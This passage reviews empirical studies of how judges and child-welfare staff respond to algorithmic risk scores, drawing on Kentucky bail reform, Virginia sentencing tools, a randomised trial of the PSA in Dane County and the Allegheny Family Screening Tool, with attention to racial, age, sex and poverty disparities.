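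These raw figures do not account for differences in charges or records, so Albright also used a method called *differences-in-differences*. For each race, it takes the change in lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts the change among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. If other events in mid-2011 affected both risk groups equally, the result is the effect of the reform. By this estimate, lenient bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, a statistically significant difference of about 8 points. The difference appeared among defendants with identical scores, while the racial gap among high-risk defendants hardly changed.

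Albright's 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, similarly found that judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, according to The Intercept (2020). This gap resembles the unequal reliance Green and Chen found among their online participants, but a statewide gap can also arise when no judge treats the two races differently.

Suppose a state has two judges, one rural and one in a city, who each grant lenient bail to 30% of defendants of both races. After the reform, the rural judge raises this rate to 50% for both races and the city judge raises it to 35%. The rural judge sees 900 of the state's 1,000 white defendants and 40 of its 200 Black defendants, and the city judge sees the rest. The statewide rate of lenient bail rises to 48.5% for white defendants and 38% for Black defendants, even though each judge treats the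 two groups alike.

Much of what happened in Kentucky fits this pattern. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in over half of the counties, but more than 30% are in a handful. When Albright allowed the overall response to the reform to vary by judge, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75%, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. According to Albright, Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found something similar for release from jail. Judges with more white defendants became more lenient, but the reform had no effect on racial disparities among defendants in the same circuit court. The finding of "no effect" therefore applies within courts, while the wider gap appears across the state as a whole.

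The data can't show whether the remaining 2 points are due to chance or to some judges following the advice less often for their Black defendants.

Differences between judges can also be related to race. A judge who resists leniency for everyone because many local defendants are Black would treat all of them alike and still widen the statewide racial gap. Albright found that for every 10 percentage points more Black defendants a judge saw, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker. The relationship stayed about the same size after accounting for judges' experience, elections and local crime, but it lost statistical significance when the analysis included whether the county was rural. The data therefore can't separate a county's racial make-up from other differences between Kentucky's cities and its countryside.

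*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* (*Kentucky Law Journal*) attributes the disparities to the risk tools and suggests more research, training for judges and perhaps a completely new algorithm. A new algorithm could reduce the 3.3-point gap that comes from the scores, but it would do little about the rest of the disparity unless judges in counties with many Black defendants also became more willing to follow it.

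### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most courts introduce risk scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to know which of them changed judges' decisions. In Kentucky, judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before recommendations were added in June 2011. If recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk, adding them should not have changed decisions.

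Albright's 2025 paper finds that lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points after the law took effect, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. But the law also required discussion of the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might have come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared cases just below and just above the high-risk cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same predicted risk, but only those with 13 get a recommendation of lenient bail. After the reform, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off. Some of that difference had other causes, since judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" and defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. Both were already true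 before the reform, when the difference was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier difference leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

The remaining problem is that some judges had not been using the risk level before the reform. Albright estimated how often judges used it from the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The rate of lenient bail differed across this cut-off by 7.9 percentage points before the reform and 9.9 percentage points after it. If judges responded to the level the same way whenever they heard it, they used it in about 80% of cases before the reform (7.9/9.9).

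The 6.2-point estimate therefore includes the effect of the level in the other 20% of cases:

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

R is the effect of the recommendation, and L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". If judges are no stricter with moderate-risk defendants than with high-risk ones, L is at least zero. L is at most 8.1 percentage points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the 6.5-percentage-point difference from before the reform. These limits put R between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants who scored 14 points, 16% received lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate for these marginal cases by 30 to 40%.

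This range does not include the statistical uncertainty in the estimates, which is considerable because Albright had less than three months of cases from before the reform. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Among people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, lenient bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%, even though judges could see without a checklist that these people were low risk.

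In a parallel from immigration detention, *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that US immigration officers almost never overrode their risk tool when it recommended detention. Albright adds that releases fell by half after the agency removed the tool's recommendations to release people, though it changed its risk predictions at the same time.

### Shielding judges from blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. If the judge sets bail that a harmless defendant can't pay, nobody finds out. In Albright's model, the judge therefore sets money bail when

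Pr(misconduct) × cost of blame > Pr(detention) × cost of detention

The left side is the judge's expected loss from lenient bail, and the right side is the expected loss from money bail. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct and a 40% chance of being unable to pay. If the judge counts the blame for misconduct as 4 and an unnecessary detention as 1, the expected loss is 0.6 for lenient bail and 0.4 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge pass half the blame to the legislature but doesn't change the judge's estimate of the risk, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.3 and the judge grants it.

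Kentucky's judges are elected, so they have reason to worry about blame. Albright also cites a report that New York judges routinely told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, someone released on low bail went on to kill. A prosecutor then faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had been out of line with the risk assessment.

The Kentucky figures are good evidence that recommendations do more than convey information about risk, but weaker evidence that judges follow them to avoid blame. Judges had to explain every override, so some may have followed the recommendations to save effort, or because they felt they ought to do what the legislature asked. Either motive would produce the same increase in lenient bail.

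The 30 to 40% increase is an average across all defendants, so the increase could be large for white defendants and small for Black defendants. Albright suggested in a 2024 draft that judges in racially mixed counties expected the recommendation to protect them less from blame, perhaps because leniency attracts more public scrutiny there. That would explain why they followed it less. Albright had no measure of how much blame judges expected, so this remains a hypothesis.

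### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia abolished parole in 1994. The state expected this to fill its prisons and wanted to free up space by jailing fewer nonviolent offenders, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. The legislature asked its sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, and courts across the state began using it in 2002.

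The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. Anyone with a violent conviction was ineligible. If a defendant's score was below a cut-off, the guidelines recommended *diversion*. This meant probation or another sentence in the community, though for someone facing prison it could also mean a shorter stay in a local jail.

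The score was a weak predictor of who would be convicted of another felony within three years. *Online Appendix*, the supplement to Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) study of the tool, reports an AUC of 0.579, compared with 0.67 for the tool that Green and Chen built. A more sophisticated model that Stevenson and Doleac trained on much more data, including race, reached only 0.591. They think this is partly because the defendants were so alike. It is easier to tell a 19-year-old drug offender from a 70-year-old leaving prison after four decades than to rank people convicted of similar minor felonies by risk.

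*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the tool's influence by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who had almost the same score but received different recommendations. Those just below it, whom the guidelines recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed or imprisoned, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. These figures come from a draft, but the later appendix also reports shorter sentences, with a difference of 1.75 months when the average sentence was about 10.7 months.

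Judges still overrode 57% of the guidelines' recommendations to divert offenders and 27% of recommendations against diversion, according to the study's figures as cited in *Risk Assessment as Policy*. As in Kentucky, decisions depended heavily on the judge. Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief reports that the strictest judges diverted only about 20% of low-risk offenders, while the most lenient diverted almost 70%.

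Virginia did not get the smaller prison population it wanted from risk scores. The diversion rate among eligible offenders fell from 34% to 33%, and the incarceration rate rose from 81% to 82%. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and these changes roughly cancelled out. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable reduction in incarceration or benefit to public safety.

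Virginia also introduced a tool for sex offenders. It could only recommend longer sentences, by raising the upper limit of the guideline range for people with high scores. According to the 2019 draft, people just above one of its cut-offs got sentences about 34% longer than those just below. But across all sex offenders, sentences fell after Virginia introduced the tool. One possible explanation is that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they had previously thought too dangerous. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They did not test it directly, but several judges told them in interviews that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The hypothesis also fits Albright's account of blame in Kentucky.

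### Young defendants in Virginia

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so Virginia's tool gave young people high scores. These scores conflicted with judges' traditional leniency toward young offenders, whom they consider less to blame.

The 2019 draft compared defendants under 23 with older ones, before and after the tool was introduced, and used offenders who were ineligible for the tool to account for other changes in sentencing. It then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

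| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants | Judges with the tool | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

The tool made sentencing harsher for young people, but judges prevented most of the increase that the algorithm would have caused on its own. The published article kept the main conclusion that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

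Judges' leniency toward young defendants may also help explain why the tool did not reduce crime. It could do so only if judges jailed the people most likely to reoffend, many of whom were young. The judges' overrides look like errors if sentences are meant to prevent crime, but they look right if sentences are meant to reflect blame, because the score then left out something important.

### Black defendants in Virginia

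Black defendants in Virginia also had higher scores on average, although the tool did not use race. Judges made this disadvantage worse when they departed from the scores. The appendix compares defendants who had the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge in the tool's first two years. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants. Women received sentences about 12% shorter than men, and young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants.

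The abstract of a later draft, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also reports that judges were more likely to follow a recommendation for leniency if the defendant was white, but it concludes that the tool neither widened nor narrowed racial differences in sentencing. Both findings can be true because the tool's effect depends on how judges had decided without it. Stevenson (2024), writing online about the study, suggested that the tool had no impact on racial disparities because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly. Judges who followed the advice more for white defendants may have been continuing that practice.

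The appendix uses two, six and seven years of data to estimate how the tool changed the racial gap. None of the estimates is statistically significant, but they don't rule out a real effect. With six years of data, the best estimate is that the tool barely changed the racial gap in the chance of incarceration and made Black defendants' sentences about 6% longer relative to white defendants'. The margin of error for sentence length runs from about 2% shorter to 15% longer.

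Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft did find that sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants in the courts of the judges whose leniency increased most when a defendant's score fell just below the cut-off. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and the rest came from judges being more likely to show leniency to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. Estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so some judges may be in this group by chance. The published article's abstract does not mention race.

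If the Virginia result holds, it is the opposite of what happened in Kentucky, where the racial gap grew because judges with many Black defendants followed the tool less. Kentucky's tool recommended leniency for nine defendants in ten, so defendants whose judges ignored it missed out on that leniency. In Virginia, greater use of the tool shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high scores, and Black defendants more often had high scores. Telling judges to follow the tool more closely could therefore narrow the racial gap in Kentucky and widen it in Virginia.

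### How judges treat poverty when they see a risk score

An experiment can invent defendants who differ only in a sensitive attribute, whereas court records contain no such pairs. In the study that Green and Chen cite, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge saw risk information. A risk score made judges harsher on the poor defendant and more lenient with the more affluent one.

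The risk information had opposite effects on the two defendants, even after the researchers accounted for the judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction, according to Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision Making*. The researchers had tentatively expected the defendant's wealth to affect sentences by the same amount with or without the information.

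A tentative explanation is that poverty can count for or against a defendant. A judge thinking about blame may see it as a partial excuse, while a judge thinking about future crime may see it as a warning sign. Risk information draws attention to future crime, so judges who would have treated poverty as a reason for leniency may instead treat it as a reason for jail. Youth can also count either way, but judges in Virginia kept much of their leniency towards young defendants after risk scores were introduced, possibly because youth is a long-established ground for a lighter sentence. The experiment on poverty used a hypothetical written case, so it can't show how strong the effect of poverty is in court.

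## A randomised trial of bail risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, which includes the city of Madison, ran a trial in which the judge at a defendant's first hearing received a risk assessment in about half of the cases, chosen in effect at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The county looked into such a tool partly because of concern about racial disparities. About 5% of its residents are Black, but 44% of the cases in the trial's first year had Black defendants.

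### From nine factors to a recommendation

The tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. Age is the only demographic factor among its nine. The rest come from the current charge and the criminal record, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. Unlike Kentucky's checklist, the PSA needs no interview and doesn't use address or income. It combines the factors, using fixed weights, into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

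A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these scores into a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own to reflect local policy, state law and resources. Dane County's could recommend a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave jail without paying anything, or one of three levels of cash bail: up to $500, $501 to $2,500, or more than $2,500. Most of the analyses reduce these four options to two, signature bond or cash bail.

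Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, and so made most of the decisions. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. Staff printed the assessment for the judge and both lawyers if the case number was even, and the software blocked printing if it was odd. A clerk gave out the numbers in sequence, so nobody could choose which group a defendant was in.

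Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court, then at whether the defendant had another case pending, and then at the score for a new arrest. He paid little attention to the violence flag and was sceptical that the recommendation was based on evidence. He called the tool the best he had and said he would be "astonished" if it made no difference.

### How far the judge's decisions moved

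Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, using only each person's first arrest in the study. The tables compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, which the researchers knew even when the judge did not.

| Without the printout (943 cases) | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
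| Judge sets cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |

| With the printout (948 cases) | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge sets cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge agreed with the tool in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) without the printout and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) with it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the printout, but the increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

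The printout hardly changed the overall rate of cash bail (25.2% without it and 25.6% with it), but it did change which defendants received cash bail. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it.

These figures may understate the tool's influence. Hanson believed that as he got used to the PSA, he got better at guessing its results in cases without a printout. He also relied more on the scores than on the recommendation, so agreement with the recommendation is an imperfect measure of how much he used the tool.

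### Errors with and without the printout

The court never learns how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, a problem known as selective labels. But randomisation made the two groups alike, so the counts that Imai and colleagues published still show how the printout changed both kinds of error.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
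| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the printout, the share of people who got a signature bond and were then arrested fell by 1.1 percentage points. The share who got cash bail and would have been arrested on a signature bond must therefore have risen by about 1.1 points. The share who got a signature bond and were not arrested rose by 0.7 points, so the share who got cash bail unnecessarily must have fallen by 0.7 points. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way.

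Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the details of each case, found no significant change in total errors or in either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. The printout didn't clearly help the judge choose which recommendations to override.

The method assumes that the printout affected defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice of bail. The way the county ran the trial gives some reason to doubt this. Defendants usually heard about the assessment because the judge mentioned it when announcing a decision. The county's pretrial services office also generally used the tool's recommended level of supervision for defendants with a printout, but made its own judgment for the others. If supervision changes behaviour, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting difference to the judge's decisions.

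### If the court had followed the tool automatically

The trial gives only a range for how well the tool would do if it decided alone. Where the judge and the tool agree, they make the same errors, which cancel out when the two are compared. In the 195 cases without a printout where the tool recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, the court later saw what the defendant did.

The judge set cash bail for 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and it is unknown how many of them would have been arrested on a signature bond. The judge was right about those who would have been, and the tool was right about the rest. These 89 people are 9.4% of the group, so the difference between the judge's error rate and the tool's could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by using outcomes from the half of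 the trial with printouts, but they could not reduce it to a single figure.

The range was still narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. This pattern was particularly strong for non-white defendants. For them, the tool also made significantly more total errors than the judge when the outcome was a new arrest or a new violent arrest. Always following the tool would therefore probably have harmed non-white defendants most.

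This is partly because the county had made its recommendations harsh. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge set it in about 25%. Only about 6% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so by that standard nearly all cash bail is unnecessary, and a higher rate of it will almost always look worse. A more lenient formula for turning the same risk scores into recommendations might have compared better with the judge.

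The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. When the outcome is a missed court date, the judge clearly does better than the tool only if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. Below that ratio, the data don't show which does better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. Llama 3 also set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They used a single prompt and a model that is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

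### Sex and race

In their first analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men the tool rated as risky. This would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. The table shows the rates of cash bail in their data.

| Defendants | Cases | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
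|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 1,491 | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Non-white | 888 | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| White | 1,003 | 23.4% | 25.0% |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12 percentage points, while the racial gap shrank from 3.9 to 1.3 points. Both changes could be due to chance. A rough calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way for the first change and about 8 for the second. The printout therefore probably didn't widen the racial gap by 8 points, as the reform in Kentucky did, but it could have widened it by 5.

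Almost all of the fall in cash bail among women came from non-white women. The judge set cash bail for 17 of 81 non-white women without the printout and 6 of 73 with it, while the rate for white women stayed at about 21%. The same cases also account for much of the narrowing of the racial gap. Because this pattern depends on about a dozen people, it could easily disappear in a larger sample.

Besides using these raw rates, Imai and colleagues divided defendants into people who would offend whatever the judge decided, people who would not offend either way, and people whom a stricter decision would stop from offending. They then asked whether the judge treated men and women within each category alike. This comparison is fairer than the raw gap because the judge's decision would have the same effect on everyone in a category. Nobody can observe which category a defendant belongs to, so to estimate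 it, Imai and colleagues had to assume that their data covered everything relevant that the judge knew. The judge had also read a police affidavit and heard from the lawyers, so the researchers tested how much their results would change if this assumption failed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this assumption by measuring only how the printout changed the judge's errors. They found no significant change for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, because the judge could become more lenient with women without making significantly more or fewer mistakes about them.

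Greiner and colleagues looked for racial differences in a larger set of 2,262 first-year cases, which included repeat arrests. Among white defendants with the harshest recommendation, signature bonds fell from 55% without the printout to 34% with it. There was no similar fall for Black defendants, but the difference between the races was not statistically significant. Its direction was the reverse of what Green and Chen found online, where high scores had more influence on judgments of Black defendants. The researchers also ran many tests. One of their four sets of fairness measures involved 84, of which about four would look significant by chance.

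Researchers disagree about whether the first-year sample was large enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered", while Greiner and colleagues say it was too small to detect effects that would matter for policy. For example, they could not rule out that the printout raised or lowered the share of defendants who missed court by up to 3.5 percentage points. A sample that can detect a large average effect may be too small to detect a change in the gap between two groups, especially when only 400 defendants are women.

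### Results from the full trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) covers all 30 months of the trial and reports that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with the second-highest score for a new arrest, 58% received signature bonds without the printout and 45% with it. But the printout had no detectable effect on missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. New arrests occurred in 27% of cases without the printout and 28% with it.

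This makes a large racial effect less likely, although the four-page summary gives no figures for racial fairness. The summary does not cover sex, so it does not show whether the printout widened the gap between men and women. The October 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues still used only about 40% of the trial's cases.

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why the tool made so little difference. The first is that the PSA did not distinguish well between defendants in Dane County, where those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail rarely changed what defendants did. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would miss court or be arrested after a signature bond but not after, for example, a low cash bail.

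If the second explanation is right, even perfect predictions would have prevented little crime. The error rates above would also have a different meaning, because they count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even someone who would have offended on cash bail too. A racial gap in cash bail would be harder to justify by risk, since cash bail would not have reduced the risk for most defendants.

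The county expanded the tool's use before the trial's results were available. In a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use.

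### Which judges override well

This trial involved essentially one judge, so it can't show how judges differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on pretrial release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova et al. used the random assignment of cases to judges to compare the judges' decisions with the algorithm's, and found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

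To find out why, Angelova and colleagues collected details from the case reports, including race, homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details to a model of judges' decisions improved its predictions for the successful judges and worsened them for the others. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though such addresses did not predict misconduct particularly well.

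The better judges seem to have responded to relevant information outside the algorithm's data (U in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation), and the others to noise (ε). The evidence is only suggestive because there were just 62 judges. Still, a finding about the average override may not show that some judges improve on the algorithm's decisions and others make them worse.

### Reviews of the evidence from courts

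Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They also see no sign that judges rely too much on the tools, and the frequent overrides in Dane County and Virginia support this view. They take the trial's null result as evidence that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice, but the trial tested one tool, mostly with one judge, who already agreed with that tool in 70% of cases without seeing its advice.

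The studies without randomisation are hard to rely on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 of them and found that the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. Viljoen and colleagues call this effect small, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%, which is a large change if real. They rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

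Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Lawson and colleagues (2024) of 21 articles. The review found little evidence that the tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, but it also found few high-quality studies. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because even a randomised trial can miss an effect that matters.

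## Screening child-abuse calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a risk score to help them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but around half of the reports involve a Black child. The county introduced the score everywhere at once, so researchers cannot compare similar cases with and without it the way they did in Dane County. Instead, they have compared staff decisions with earlier ones, or with those that would have resulted from using the score alone, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

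### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. For the other reports, which mostly concern neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the home. These discretionary reports make up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool.

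Before 2016, staff could look up a family's records in a county database, but they had little guidance on how to use them and almost never learned how their decisions turned out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. The caseworker who takes the call gathers information, recommends whether to investigate and runs the tool. A supervisor then sees the score and makes the final decision. The investigators who visit the home don't see the score.

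*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which the county used until November 2018. One statistical model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Another estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The screen showed one score for the whole family, the highest that either model gave to any child in the report. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a later version that predicts only removal from the home.

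A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" label, but the supervisor could still decline to investigate if they documented the reasons. Later versions hide the score in these cases and show a "High Risk Protocol" notice if at least one child is 16 or younger. In November 2018 the county added a "Low Risk Protocol", which recommends against investigating some families with low scores and no young children. Staff can override this recommendation without a supervisor's approval, so it is easier to add an investigation than to decline one.

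The tool does not use race, but it uses records of past reports to the agency, court cases, time in jail and treatment in public mental-health and addiction services. The first version also used welfare payments, which the county later dropped. These records are proxies for poverty, and for race, because Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average. Private treatment leaves no such record, and one caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that families with private insurance score lower "because those people go to private therapists". The county replied that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families without benefits. A supervisor pointed out that families on benefits may still score higher because of other records that tend to accompany poverty.

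The tool predicts new reports and removals, which raises the problem of label bias. A new report depends on someone deciding to call, and a removal depends on an investigator and a court. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily for the same conduct, a tool that predicts new reports will give those families higher scores even if their children are no worse off.

### When the tool displayed wrong scores

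For more than a year after the launch, a software fault made some database searches return zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far enough off to add or remove the mandatory label. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and used the fault as a natural experiment. If staff simply followed the displayed score, they would treat two cases with the same displayed score alike, whether or not it was correct.

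Staff investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those where the label was wrong, overriding it in the rest. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in these underestimated cases led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% in the other cases.

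Staff could catch these errors partly because they had heard the call and could still see the family's correct records in the database, which did not match the faulty score. The study is less informative about bias, because a biased score can match the records if the records themselves are biased.

The fault also didn't occur at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova tried to account for this in a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They again found that staff avoided missing children whose scores were too low, but also found a hint of automation bias in the 41 cases with a wrong mandatory label. Staff seemed to investigate these cases more often than similar cases without the label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result is conclusive with so few cases. Staff may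 have followed wrong labels too often, even if they followed them less often than correct ones.

The later paper also compares, across racial groups and neighbourhoods, the share of reports that staff investigated. Its "tool alone" column shows what these shares would have been if the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores. Poorer neighbourhoods are those where at least 20% of families live below the poverty line.

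| Share investigated | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Racial gap | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| Poverty gap | 5 points | 1 point | 11 points |

The racial gap stayed the same after the county adopted the tool. The poverty gap nearly closed, but Fogliato and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the tool on either gap after accounting for case details. They also found no clear sign that staff relied on the score differently for the two racial groups. At any given score, however, staff were more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, both before and after 2016.

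### If the score had decided alone

Cheng and colleagues also compared staff decisions with those of a hypothetical agency that relied only on the score. They assumed that this agency would investigate every child who scored 15 or more, the range that the tool displayed as high risk. They concluded that staff had cut the racial gap from 20 points to 9.

In April 2022, just before the researchers presented the paper, the county told them that their data misidentified some children and that there was a better way to exclude families with open cases. It then sent them new files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

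| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Original data, staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Original data, tool alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Corrected data, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Corrected data, staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Corrected data, tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

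After the correction, the gap in staff decisions was still 10.8 points smaller than the gap the tool would have produced alone, so the main result held. But the gap was only 0.7 points smaller than before staff had the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff therefore kept the tool from widening the gap, though these figures are little evidence that they treated the two groups more equally than before.

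The choice of cut-off exaggerates the contrast between the staff and the tool. In the corrected data, a cut-off of 15 would have had the county investigate about 59% of Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. A stricter cut-off would have brought the totals closer together. But if the county had investigated only the children with removal scores of 18 or more, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still wider than the staff's, even though far fewer families would have faced an investigation. Fogliato and colleagues, who kept the number of investigations fixed, also found a wider gap for the tool alone.

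The corrections also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the tool's decisions were more accurate than staff's (51.0% versus 46.5%), but in the corrected data they were less accurate (48.4% versus 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now think neither result supports a clear conclusion. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Both outcomes depend partly on whether the county investigated, so nobody knows how the tool's choices would have turned out where staff chose differently.

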